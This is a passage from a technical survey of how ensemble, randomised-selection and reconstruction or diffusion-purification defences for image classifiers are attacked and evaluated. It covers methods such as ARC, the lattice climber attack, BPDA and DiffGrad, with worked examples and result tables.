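| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 48.9% |
| Both | 85.0% | 72.3% | 57.8% | 40.8% |

Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. It slightly raised accuracy under attack at the smallest budget, 0.01, but lowered it by 8.1 points at 0.03. Diversity can therefore be worthwhile for a designer who cares most about clean images and very small perturbations, but it does not replace adversarial training at the usual budget. The accuracies under attack were measured with PGD alone, so a stronger attack might change the small gain at 0.01.

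#### Why larger ensembles did worse

More members did not help the combined method at the larger budget of 0.03. With averaged probabilities, the strongest attack left 42.65% accuracy for three members, 40.75% for five and 39.35% for eight. Yu and colleagues concluded that larger ensembles can harm robustness.

Yang and colleagues had already offered an explanation based more on training than on ensemble size. Each member's training loss has one term for its own adversarial examples and one diversity term for each other member's examples. Going from three members to eight raises the number of diversity terms from two to seven, so adversarial training counts for less. When Yang and colleagues halved the weight of the diversity terms for eight members, robustness at larger budgets improved and clean accuracy fell.

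Ensembles with adversarial training alone did not get worse as they grew. Under PGD at 0.03, they kept 48.2% with three members, 48.5% with five and 48.9% with eight. The increase is too small to mean much on 1,000 images, but the results give no sign that adding members is harmful in itself. They also suggest that averaging additional robust networks of the same kind helps little.

#### Attacking every majority

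Testing a voting ensemble of robust members requires an attack designed for the vote. With an odd number of members, the vote can fail only if more than half of them are wrong. A tester can list every group of members just large enough to form a majority and run a hardest-output attack on each group. The tester counts the image as lost if the actual vote fails in any run.

Attacking each smallest majority separately avoids wasting the perturbation on members whose votes the attacker does not need. If members 1 and 2 share a weakness but member 3 has the opposite one, an attack on all three may fail where an attack on the first two succeeds. Trying every smallest majority takes little compute for small ensembles, but the number of majorities grows quickly, from 3 for three members to 10 for five, 35 for seven and 6,435 for fifteen.

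Fooling a majority of the models is not always enough, because the wrong votes may split. In an ensemble of five, two votes for the true class beat three votes for three different wrong classes. An attack can prevent this by pushing the whole majority towards the same wrong class. Five models have ten possible majorities of three, and CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so this takes 90 targeted runs per image. A tester should keep the untargeted runs as well, because a wrong class can sometimes win with fewer than half the votes.

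### What diversity can contribute

A standard identity from ensemble learning separates the quality of the members from their diversity. Let $p_i$ be the probability that member i gives the true class on an altered image, and $\bar p$ the average over M members. Then

$$(1-\bar p)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (1-p_i)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The left side is the squared error of the ensemble. The first term on the right is the average error of its members, and the second is their diversity. If two members give the true class 0.9 and 0.1, their average error is 0.41, their diversity is 0.16 and the ensemble's error is 0.25. If both give it 0.1, their average error is 0.81 and their diversity is 0, so the ensemble's error is also 0.81.

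Diversity can thus reduce the harm when only some members fail, but not when they all fail in the same way. Robustness depends on how much diversity remains at the attacker's best perturbation, which may be far less than on clean images or under attacks on single members.

In Yang and colleagues' DVERGE ensemble of three models, perturbations of size 0.03 that fooled one member fooled another only 3–6% of the time, compared with 60–70% for ADP. But when PGD attacked all three DVERGE members together with perturbations of the same size, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 2.2%.

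## What changes when the defence picks one member at random?

A randomised ensemble answers each query with a single member, drawing member i with probability $\alpha_i$. The score for an altered image is therefore an expected accuracy:

$$A(x+\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i \, \mathbf{1}\left[m_i(x+\delta) > 0\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if member i is right and 0 if it is wrong. When the members' probabilities are equal, this is the random-choice score. The robust accuracy is the average, over the test images, of the lowest A that a permitted perturbation can produce.

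Only one member runs on each query, so an ensemble of five needs no more computation per answer than a single network, although it needs five times the memory. The score applies when the attacker gets one try per image. An attacker who can resubmit the same altered image until it works only has to fool one member, so all-correct scoring would be more appropriate.

### The game-theoretic case

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat the problem as a game. The defender picks a classifier, the attacker picks perturbations, and the attacker incurs a small penalty λ for altering an input. Pinot and colleagues prove that no pair of fixed choices is stable. The best attack pushes vulnerable inputs just across the decision boundary, so the strip next to the boundary that they came from now contains only inputs of the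 other class. The defender would then do better to change the classifier's answer inside that strip, but this would create a new boundary to attack.

A mixture can keep the original classifier most of the time and otherwise use one that gives the opposite answer in the strip. In a small drawn example, attacks succeed on 8 points against the original classifier, on 7 after adversarial training, and on 6.5 on average against an even mixture. Pinot and colleagues prove that some mixture of this kind beats any fixed classifier in their game. But the gain in their proof is smaller than λ and shrinks to zero as the penalty does. Ordinary robust accuracy includes no penalty, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement in it. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) extends the analysis to attackers who also randomise.

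Boosted adversarial training applies this idea with two networks. The first gets ordinary adversarial training, and the second gets standard training on adversarial examples made against the first. Pinot and colleagues used the first network with probability 0.8 and reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the method with smaller networks and measured a gain of about 15 points with the same kind of attack.

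### EOT and the exact expectation

PGD needs a gradient, but a random defence can give a different gradient on every run. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients over many runs, so the attack follows a direction that works on average. EOT was originally designed to make adversarial examples that survive changing conditions in the real world. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker has to estimate the average from samples, and too few samples can bias the attack.

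A small ensemble needs no sampling. The attacker can compute the loss of every member and weight it by the member's probability:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i L_i(x+\delta, y)$$

Expected-loss PGD runs PGD on this sum, which requires M gradients per step. If the members' probabilities are equal, this is the summed-loss attack. The attacker could also average the members' logits before computing the loss, but Dbouk and Shanbhag found that this makes little or no difference.

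The expected cross-entropy is exact, but the perturbation that maximises it may not be the one that minimises expected accuracy. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) point out in *Lattice Climber Attack* that the sum of losses would be the right objective if each loss were 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. PGD cannot follow such a loss because it is flat almost everywhere, so attackers use cross-entropy instead.

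### Attacking a classifier that is not in the ensemble

Dbouk and Shanbhag analyse the fault for linear classifiers with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. If $w_i$ are the weights of member i and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that it gives to the wrong class, the gradient of the expected cross-entropy is

$$-y \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i \lambda_i w_i$$

A weighted sum of the linear members' weights defines another linear classifier. Each step of expected-loss PGD is therefore identical to a step of ordinary PGD against an auxiliary classifier, which may not resemble any member. An example that fools the auxiliary classifier helps the attacker only if it also fools a member.

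Their proof that the attack can fail uses two members with opposite weights and equal margins. The two gradients cancel, so an attack that starts at the original input never moves, although a large enough step in either direction would fool one member. A random start would break this tie, but it doesn't cure every failure. Suppose again that an attacker controls two changes, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and that two equally likely members have the margins

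$$m_1 = 1 - a + 0.1b, \qquad m_2 = 1.1 - b$$

Raising b lowers the second margin ten times as fast as it raises the first. Expected-loss PGD therefore raises both a and b from any starting point and ends at (1, 1), where both margins are 0.1 and both members are right. At (1, −1), the first margin is −0.1, so the first member is wrong and the expected accuracy is 50%. The attack misses this point because the average cross-entropy is lower there, at 0.43 compared with 0.64 at (1, 1).

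### ARC step by step

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers) to avoid this. It works on one member at a time and checks the expected accuracy itself, not a loss. For linear two-class members, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start with no perturbation and sort the members by probability, with the most likely first.
2. For the current member, compute the distance ζ from the original input to its decision boundary and the direction g that reaches the boundary fastest. For a per-pixel limit, ζ is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, and g is the FGSM direction.
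3. Add βg to the current perturbation δ and rescale the result to the full budget ε.
4. Keep the new perturbation if the expected accuracy does not rise. Otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Move to the next member.

The size of β matters because each step starts from a perturbation aimed at earlier members. If the boundary is within reach (ζ < ε), ARC uses

$$\beta = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon - \zeta}\left|\frac{y\, w \cdot \delta}{\lVert w \rVert} + \zeta\right| + \rho$$

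where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the sum of the absolute weights for a per-pixel limit and ρ is a small positive number. This is enough to fool the current member wherever the earlier steps ended. It may undo their work, which is why step 4 checks the whole ensemble.

In the example above, ARC moves to (1, −1) when it attacks the first member, and the expected accuracy falls to 50%. No permitted change fools the second member, so this is the best possible attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that when linear two-class members all classify the original input correctly, ARC finds a harmful perturbation whenever one exists, though it may not be the most harmful one.

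Neural networks have curved boundaries, so ARC treats each member as linear near the current image. It estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class by dividing the gap between the two scores by the size of that gap's gradient, then aims for the nearest boundary. It passes through the members many times, taking a limited step in each pass. The guarantee no longer holds. Checking every rival class is slow when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, checking only the four highest-scoring rivals cut the running time from 50 minutes to less than 4 minutes and raised the measured accuracy from 17.32% to 17.45%.

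### What ARC revealed

The table compares each pair of networks built by boosted adversarial training to its first member, an adversarially trained network. The attack budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Networks | Single network, PGD | Random pair, expected-loss PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-10 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
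| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The ResNet-20 pair went from 15 points ahead of the single network to 5 points behind when the pair faced ARC. The 5-point gap is exaggerated, because the single network faced PGD instead. Under ARC, the single network kept 42.36% accuracy and the pair was less than two points behind it, so adding the second member still did not improve robustness.

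On its own, this second member had 0% accuracy under PGD. Dbouk and Shanbhag had given the first member a probability of about 0.9, chosen to maximise accuracy under expected-loss PGD. Under ARC, the best probability for the first member was 1, which means never using the second.

Attacking each member separately would have exposed the problem. PGD against the first member makes it wrong on 54.34% of the images, so expected accuracy on those images is at most 10%. On the remaining 45.66%, PGD against the second member leaves an expected accuracy of at most 90%. Choosing the better attack for each image therefore gives at most 0.1 × 54.34% + 0.9 × 45.66% = 46.5%, far below the 61.10% measured with expected-loss PGD. The original result fails a similar check. If the first member was as robust as the 42% network, attacking it alone would leave at most 0.8 × 42% + 20% = 53.6%, which is less than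 the reported 55%.

#### Why restarts made the attack weaker

For the ResNet-20 pair, measured accuracy rose when more effort went into the attack, although it should have fallen. Under expected-loss PGD, accuracy was 61.10% when the attack started at the original image, 62.80% with one random start and 62.95% with ten restarts. The attack with restarts kept the run with the highest expected loss. As in the example with a and b, a perturbation with a higher loss can fool fewer members, so this selection can discard a better attack.

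This explains how ten restarts can do worse than one random start, but it accounts for a rise of only 0.15 points. The larger rise came from the random start itself, possibly because of the same mismatch between loss and accuracy. A tester can avoid the selection problem by keeping the run with the lowest expected accuracy, so that extra restarts cannot raise the measured accuracy.

#### Members that resist each other's attacks

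Dbouk and Shanbhag tested a set of three DVERGE members, with one picked at random with equal probabilities. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 43.36% under expected-loss PGD, close to the result for an adversarially trained ResNet-20, but 14.88% under ARC. DVERGE looks well suited to random choice because attacks on one member rarely fool another, but each of these three members had no accuracy left under attacks aimed at itself.

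### Fooling several members together

Attacking one member at a time can also miss points that fool every member. In the earlier two-margin example, with $m_1 = 1 - 3a$ and $m_2 = 0.5 + a - b$, a small triangle of points fools both outputs. One pass of ARC misses it whichever output comes first, because the full-size step against the second target undoes the success against the first. The defence is left with an expected accuracy of 50%, although 0% is possible.

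Gnecco Heredia and colleagues tested ARC and expected-loss PGD on two linear classifiers while changing the angle between them. Each attack was better at some angles. Their own lattice climber attack keeps a pool of members that it can fool together:

1. Start with an empty pool and take the members in order of probability.
2. Add the next member to the pool and run PGD on the sum of the pool's clipped margins, the loss that Perdomo and Singer used.
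3. If the result fools the whole pool, keep the new member and the new perturbation. Otherwise drop the member and return to the previous perturbation.

In the two-margin example, the attack first fools output 1, then adds output 2 and looks for a point that fools both. With small enough steps, it ends inside the triangle. For neural networks, PGD may fail to find such a point, so the attack keeps any perturbation that lowers the expected accuracy and resets the pool to the members that this perturbation fools.

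If the members are linear two-class classifiers and PGD has suitable settings, no other member can be added to the final pool. The attack may still not be the best one, which is NP-hard to find. For example, fooling members 1 and 2 together could prevent the attack from fooling a larger group, such as 3, 4 and 5.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compared the three attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, mostly using the trained networks that Yang and colleagues had published with DVERGE.

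| Random ensemble | Expected-loss PGD | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 DVERGE members | 39.2% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| 8 DVERGE members | 31.7% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| 8 GAL members | 3.9% | 11.7% | 15.9% |
| 3 ADP members | 0.4% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 3 adversarially trained members | 47.2% | 47.7% | 42.4% |
| 8 adversarially trained members | 47.5% | 50.3% | 44.3% |

Three DVERGE members kept 1.9% accuracy under attack when the defence picked one of them at random. Yang and colleagues measured about the same accuracy, 2.2%, under PGD when they averaged three members. Random selection therefore gave this ensemble no visible protection.

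No attack was the strongest against every ensemble. Expected-loss PGD did best against ADP and the large GAL ensemble, whose members seem to share weaknesses that an attack on all of them can exploit. It also used more steps and restarts (up to 500 steps and five restarts) than the lattice climber (50 steps and no restarts). ARC was no stronger than expected-loss PGD against adversarially trained members, so low accuracy under ARC on one kind of ensemble doesn't show that ARC is a sufficient test for another. A tester can run all three attacks and use the lowest expected accuracy for each image.

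### Randomised ensembles that defeat AutoAttack

Random choice can also hide a weakness that standard tests would find. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of an image classifier. They trained only the denoiser, using adversarial examples, a tiny learning rate and at most one pass through the data. The denoiser barely changed the images but caused severe gradient masking.

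They then made a randomised ensemble of three such combinations. The table shows results on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, for classifiers that had first been adversarially trained at a budget of only 2/255.

| Attack | One network with denoiser | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, followed by Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
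| Adaptive attack that bypasses the denoiser | 15.2% | 18.2% |

Square Attack, which needs no gradients, worked against the single network but failed against the ensemble, probably because it compares the scores of successive queries to decide which changes to keep. If a different member answers each query, the score may change because the member did. Random choice therefore stops an attacker from using Square Attack in place of the gradient attacks that the denoiser blocks.

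The adaptive attack makes adversarial examples for the classifiers without their denoisers, then gives them to the complete defence. This works because the denoisers leave images almost unchanged. The gap between 90.8% and 18.2% is far larger than the sampling errors, which Boytsov and colleagues put at 2.5 and 3.6 points respectively.

AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a random defence and suggests a version that uses EOT. That version contains only gradient attacks, so Boytsov and colleagues had to add Square Attack themselves.

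Random choice alone did not defeat AutoAttack. Another test used an ensemble of three networks with different architectures, adversarially trained at 8/255, and no denoisers. Ordinary PGD, which took each gradient from a randomly drawn member, reduced accuracy to 64%. AutoAttack reduced it to 47%, slightly below the members' average of 52% when PGD attacked each one individually.

### When randomising can help

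The year after ARC, its designers worked out when random choice has a real benefit. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an exact condition for two members. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the members' error rates under the best possible attacks. Let D be the share of images on which an attacker can fool either member but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. Random choice beats the better member if and only if

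$$D > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

When the condition holds, equal probabilities are best, and the error rate is $(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - D)/2$. When it fails, always using the better member is best. A split such as 0.9 and 0.1 is never the only best choice because, on each side of one half, the error rate changes linearly with the probability of picking a given member.

The invented table of 100 images satisfies the condition. Each output has an error rate of 65%, and group D contains 20 images. The formula gives an error rate of (65% + 65% − 20%)/2 = 55%, which matches the 45% accuracy calculated earlier for random choice.

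Boosted adversarial training makes the condition hard to meet, because the second member it produces has an error rate of 100%. The formula also implies that no such pair can exceed 50% accuracy unless the first member exceeds 50% on its own. The 61.10% measured for the two ResNet-20s therefore cannot be their true robust accuracy.

For any number of members, random choice is never less robust than always using the worst member. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that averaging logits has no such guarantee. There is also a limit to what random choice can achieve. With the members sorted from the lowest error rate to the highest, the ensemble's error rate is at least

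$$\min_{k} \frac{\eta_k}{k}$$

Picking at random among five members that each have an error rate of 58% could in principle reduce the error rate to 11.6%, but only if no perturbation fooled more than one member. Real networks share far too many weaknesses for that.

#### A defence based on the theory

The condition for two members suggests training both to be robust while making it hard to fool them together. BARRE, the defence in the same paper, starts with an adversarially trained network. Each new member begins as a copy of the previous one and trains on perturbations that target the whole ensemble, including the new member. This prevents the total collapse seen in the second member of boosted adversarial training. BARRE also adjusts the probability of picking each member as it trains.

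With ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, ARC gave these results:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ARC |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 73.18% | 41.99% |
| Random choice of five trained independently | 73.90% | 45.77% |
| Random choice of five trained with BARRE | 76.28% | 47.35% |

Random choice among ordinary adversarially trained networks accounts for most of the gain over a single network, and BARRE's training method adds 1.6 points. The saving in computation may matter more. Four BARRE members, with one picked at random for each answer, had 46.44% accuracy. Averaging four networks trained with a method called MRBoost gave 46.34% and needed four times as much computation per answer.

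The lattice climber later reduced these gains by an unknown amount. At a budget of 0.03, a five-member BARRE ensemble kept 50.6% accuracy under expected-loss PGD, 49.9% under ARC and 46.1% under the lattice climber. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that such ensembles are often only about as robust as a single network. For BARRE, they compare the ensemble's ARC result with an earlier PGD result for one ResNet-20, which understates the benefit. A fair comparison would need a lattice climber result for a matching single network, which they do not give.

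BARRE's designers and Gnecco Heredia's team both found that training on examples from expected-loss PGD produced more robust ensembles than training on examples from ARC, even though expected-loss PGD is often the weaker attack.

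## How are defences that classify several reconstructions attacked?

A randomised ensemble passes one image to different classifiers. A reconstruction defence instead rebuilds the image several times and passes every version to the same classifier, in the hope that rebuilding removes the perturbation. With two reconstructions, the pipeline is

$$x \;\to\; R_1(x),\, R_2(x) \;\to\; m_1 = m(R_1(x), y),\;\; m_2 = m(R_2(x), y) \;\to\; \text{decision rule}$$

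$R_1$ and $R_2$ may be two different autoencoders, or two runs of one generative model with different random numbers.

### The gradient through both reconstructions

The attack losses for several outputs, such as the summed loss or the largest margin, work here without changes. The gradient is different because the attacker controls the input x and not the rebuilt images. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{i=1}^{2} \frac{\partial J}{\partial m_i} \left(\frac{\partial R_i}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_r m(r, y)\Big|_{r = R_i(x)}$$

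The last factor is the classifier's gradient at the rebuilt image. The middle matrix contains the effect of each input pixel on each rebuilt pixel, so multiplying by it converts the gradient with respect to the rebuilt image into a gradient with respect to the input. The first factor is the weight that the chosen attack loss gives to that output.

```
x' = x for FGSM, or a random point within the budget for PGD
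repeat T times:
    r_1, r_2 = R_1(x'), R_2(x')
    m_1, m_2 = margins of the classifier on r_1 and r_2
    J  = attack loss computed from m_1 and m_2
    g  = gradient of J with respect to x', through R_1 and R_2
    x' = x' - α · sign(g)
    x' = x' clipped to the budget and to valid brightness
score the defence on new reconstructions of x'
```

For FGSM, T = 1 and α = ε. The attack clips only the input, because the reconstructions may lie further than ε from the original. If the reconstructions are random, each step must average the gradient over several fresh draws (EOT).

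### Which part of the pipeline is under attack?

Testers sometimes attack the classifier alone and then pass the adversarial example through the reconstructions, or attack one reconstruction and ignore the rest. Neither method is a white-box test of the whole defence.

Take the two-pixel classifier whose margin for class A is $3r_1 - 2r_2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are now the pixels of the rebuilt image. The first reconstruction keeps the first pixel, the second replaces it with the average of both pixels, and both set the second pixel to 0.6. The two margins are then

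$$m_1 = 3x_1 - 1.2, \qquad m_2 = 1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 1.2$$

The bare classifier's gradient is (3, −2). Through the two reconstructions, it becomes (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5), so brightening the second pixel lowers the bare classifier's margin but raises the second output's margin. The table shows the margins after FGSM with a budget of 0.25.

| FGSM aimed at | Altered image | Bare classifier | $m_1$ | $m_2$ |
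|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Bare classifier | (0.35, 0.75) | −0.45 | −0.15 | 0.45 |
| First reconstruction | (0.35, 0.5) | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.075 |
| Both reconstructions | (0.35, 0.25) | 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.30 |

Only the last attack makes both outputs wrong, and it does so with an image that the bare classifier gets right.

The difference is just as large on real defences. GDMP cleans images with a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into images step by step. Its designers attacked the bare classifier and reported 90.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attacked the whole pipeline and measured 19.53%. An attack on the bare classifier is still a useful addition, because it sometimes succeeds where gradients through the purifier fail, as it did against Boytsov and colleagues' denoisers.

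Changing how a reconstruction looks is a different goal from changing its predicted class, so loss terms that disturb the purifier's images are no substitute for a loss on the label. Moving a rebuilt two-pixel image by (0.2, 0.3) alters both pixels but leaves the margin unchanged, since 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. The smaller change (−0.2, 0) lowers the margin by 0.6. The attack in *DiffAttack* (2023) adds loss terms that disturb the purifier's intermediate images. Kassis and colleagues compared it with a plain attack on the label, using the same gradient code for both. With the extra terms, accuracy under a majority vote was 2.35 points lower for GDMP on CIFAR-10 but 9.4 points higher for another purifier on ImageNet.

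### BPDA and Defense-GAN

Some reconstruction steps have no useful gradient, for example rounding or a long search for the best match. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), introduced in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, runs the real defence in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth stand-in only when computing the gradient. A purifier should return something close to its input, so the simplest stand-in is a function that changes nothing:

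$$\nabla_x m(R(x), y) \approx \nabla_r m(r, y)\Big|_{r=R(x)}$$

In BPDA, the attacker takes the classifier's gradient at the rebuilt image and applies it directly to the input. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack that uses exact gradients.

PixelDefend, which searches for a highly probable image close to the input, had a claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner cut this to 9% with BPDA. When they also replaced the forward pass with an approximation, the attack did not work at all.

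BPDA can also fail. In the two-pixel example, the stand-in that returns its input unchanged gives the gradient (3, −2) for both reconstructions. FGSM then produces (0.35, 0.75), the same image it produces when attacking the bare classifier, and the second output stays correct. High accuracy under BPDA is therefore weak evidence of robustness when the reconstruction changes the image a lot.

Defense-GAN was an early test of both ideas. Its generator G turns a vector z into a picture of a digit. The defence looks for the generated picture closest to the input, using gradient descent from several random starts, and classifies that picture:

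$$R(x) = G\left(\arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert\right)$$

The defence's designers attacked it by differentiating through the whole search. Even with no limit on the size of the perturbation, their attack fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time. The attack was broken, because an attacker with no limit could replace an image of a 3 with an image of a 7.

Athalye and colleagues first looked for adversarial examples among the images the generator can produce. They found one for every image they tried, with perturbations about 1.4 times as large as the unprotected classifier required. A perfect search would return such an example unchanged, and the classifier would get it wrong. The actual search is imperfect and changes the example slightly, which was often enough to make the attack fail. Attacking the actual defence with BPDA reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 55%. That figure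 is an upper bound on its accuracy under attack, and some of the remaining accuracy comes from errors in the search rather than from the principle behind the defence.

### MagNet's choice of autoencoders

*MagNet* (2017) presents a defence in which detectors reject images that look unlike the training data, and an autoencoder called the reformer moves the remaining images closer to that data. It also proposes training several autoencoders and picking one at random at run time, so that an attacker cannot prepare for a particular one.

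This is the decision rule of a randomised ensemble, with autoencoders in place of members, so a white-box attacker can run PGD on the sum of the clipped margins from all the autoencoders. The same perturbation also has to pass the detectors. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet with perturbations only slightly larger than those needed against an undefended network. An existing attack, used unchanged, succeeded every time against APE-GAN, a similar defence built on a different kind of generative model.

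### Capsule networks that check their own reconstructions

A reconstruction can also serve as a check on the classifier's answer. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, used a capsule network, which represents each class by a small vector, or capsule. The longest vector determines the predicted class, and a second network can rebuild the input from the capsule of any class. The defence rejects an image if any of three checks fails:

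- The reconstruction from the predicted class lies too far from the input.
- The reconstruction from some other class lies closer to the input.
- The classifier assigns the reconstruction from the predicted class to a different class.

The last check needs special training. Without it, the check rejected 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

An attacker who wants class t must obtain that label and also pass the checks. Qin and colleagues' attack takes two kinds of step in each round. The first is an ordinary PGD step towards t. The second lowers a combined reconstruction loss:

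$$\ell_r = \alpha_1 \lVert r_t - x' \rVert - \alpha_2 \,\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq t} \lVert r_k - x' \rVert + \alpha_3\, \mathrm{CE}(f(r_t),\, t)$$

Here $r_k$ is the reconstruction from the capsule of class k, f is the classifier and n is the number of classes. The formula assumes the first step has already produced the label t. The first term concerns how the reconstruction looks, and the last how the classifier labels it. The best weights were 1, 0 and 20. Attacking the middle check weakened the whole attack, perhaps because all the reconstructions share information about the background, so pushing some away from the input also pushes the others away.

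On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the checks set to reject 5% of clean images, the attack fooled the classifier and passed all three checks on 28.9% of images. Two earlier detectors missed 97.8% and 98.4% of attacks designed for them. A stronger attack might succeed on more than 28.9% of images, because this one gives the label and the checks fixed weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and Bryniarski and colleagues later showed that fixed weights can waste much of a perturbation.

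Qin and colleagues also asked people to label images of house numbers attacked with a budget of 16/255. Among successful, undetected attacks made on a substitute network, people saw the attacker's target digit in 69.7% of cases, compared with 14.3% for an ordinary network. When people see the target digit, the original label is arguably no longer correct, so it would be unfair to count the image as a failure of the defence. White-box attacks produced fewer of these images, and on CIFAR-10 the attacked images did not reliably resemble the target class.

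### Diffusion purification

A diffusion purifier first adds random noise to the image, enough to drown the perturbation but not the object, and then removes the noise in many small steps:

$$x_T = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\eta, \qquad x_{k-1} = D_k(x_k)$$

Here η is random noise, a sets how much of the image remains, and each $D_k$ is one denoising step that uses a large neural network. The classifier's input is $x_0$. In the tests for DiffAttack, too little noise made the gradients easy for an attacker to compute, and too much reduced accuracy on clean images.

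DiffPure is the best-known purifier of this kind. Its designers measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 70.64%, using AutoAttack with approximate gradients, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

#### Why the gradients were wrong

The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step:

$$\nabla_x J = \sqrt{a}\left(\frac{\partial D_T}{\partial x_T}\right)^{\top} \cdots \left(\frac{\partial D_1}{\partial x_1}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{x_0} J$$

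DiffPure uses 100 steps on CIFAR-10, and storing the internal calculations of all 100 network passes takes too much memory. Some testers therefore approximated the gradient. Others used checkpointing, which stores only the intermediate images and recalculates each step during the backward pass. This gives the exact gradient as long as the recalculated steps match the originals.

Kassis and colleagues found several mismatches between how attacks calculated the images and how they calculated the gradients. A common software library changes the number format of the starting time, so a recalculation that omits this change uses slightly different times. The error builds up from step to step. On one test image, it exceeded 90% of the length of the correct gradient after about 30 steps and reached 100% after the usual 100 steps. The code for another attack, DiffHammer, calculated the images with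 small steps but the gradients as if the steps had been larger.

GDMP also uses the input as a guide at every denoising step, so the input affects the result along many extra paths that earlier attack code ignored. In MimicDiffusion, the input affects the result only through these paths, because denoising starts from pure noise. MimicDiffusion's reported accuracy was 92.67%. When the attack included the missing gradients, the accuracy of a majority vote over 128 reconstructions was 25.78%.

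Kassis and colleagues' own module, DiffGrad, saves the intermediate images and the random seed. During the backward pass, it repeats each step with the same noise and time, computes that step's gradient and discards the rest. The researchers checked that every recalculated image matched the stored one exactly.

The next table compares methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with one reconstruction of each final image.

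| Purifier | Gradient method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Approximation by its designers | 70.64% |
| DiffPure | Earlier checkpointing | 62.11% |
| DiffPure | Fewer, larger denoising steps | 48.28% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 46.88% |
| DiffPure | DiffGrad | 48.05% |
| GDMP | None (bare classifier) | 90.06% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% |
| GDMP | Fewer, larger denoising steps | 24.53% |
| GDMP | DiffGrad | 19.53% |

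DiffGrad needed only 10 attack steps, while some other methods used up to 100, but against DiffPure it did no better than the best earlier methods. Kassis and colleagues tested 256 images, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points for results near 50%, so the last three DiffPure results are indistinguishable. A good approximation of the gradient can evidently be enough, and a faulty "exact" gradient can be much worse.

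#### One reconstruction, many, or a vote

The defence draws new noise on each run, so it may classify the same altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose the classifier misclassifies a share p of an image's possible reconstructions, always as the same wrong class. The draws are independent for a fixed image, so the chance of a correct result depends only on p and the scoring rule.

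| Scoring rule | p = 20% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One reconstruction | 80% | 40% |
| All of 11 must be right | 9% | less than 0.01% |
| Majority of 11 | 99% | 25% |

The image with p = 20% looks fairly robust, very vulnerable or almost perfectly safe, depending on the rule. A vote makes the more common answer even more likely, so it helps the defence when p is below one half and hurts it when p is above.

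Over a large test set, one fresh reconstruction per image gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy when the attacker has a single try, so Kassis and colleagues go a little far in calling tests of a single reconstruction statistically invalid. But such a test gives little information about any particular image, and it badly understates the risk if an attacker can resubmit the same image, as a spammer can. Wang, Fu and colleagues had already made the point about resubmission in *DiffHammer* (2024).

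Kassis and colleagues therefore scored each image in two ways. Under the stricter score, an image fails if the classifier mislabels any of its N reconstructions at any step of the attack. The other score uses a majority vote over their labels. They ran AutoAttack for up to 100 steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a larger classifier than in the previous table.

| Purifier | N | Lost if any is wrong | Majority vote |
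|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% |
| DiffPure | 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% |
| GDMP | 1 | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| GDMP | 10 | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP | 128 | 5.47% | 32.81% |

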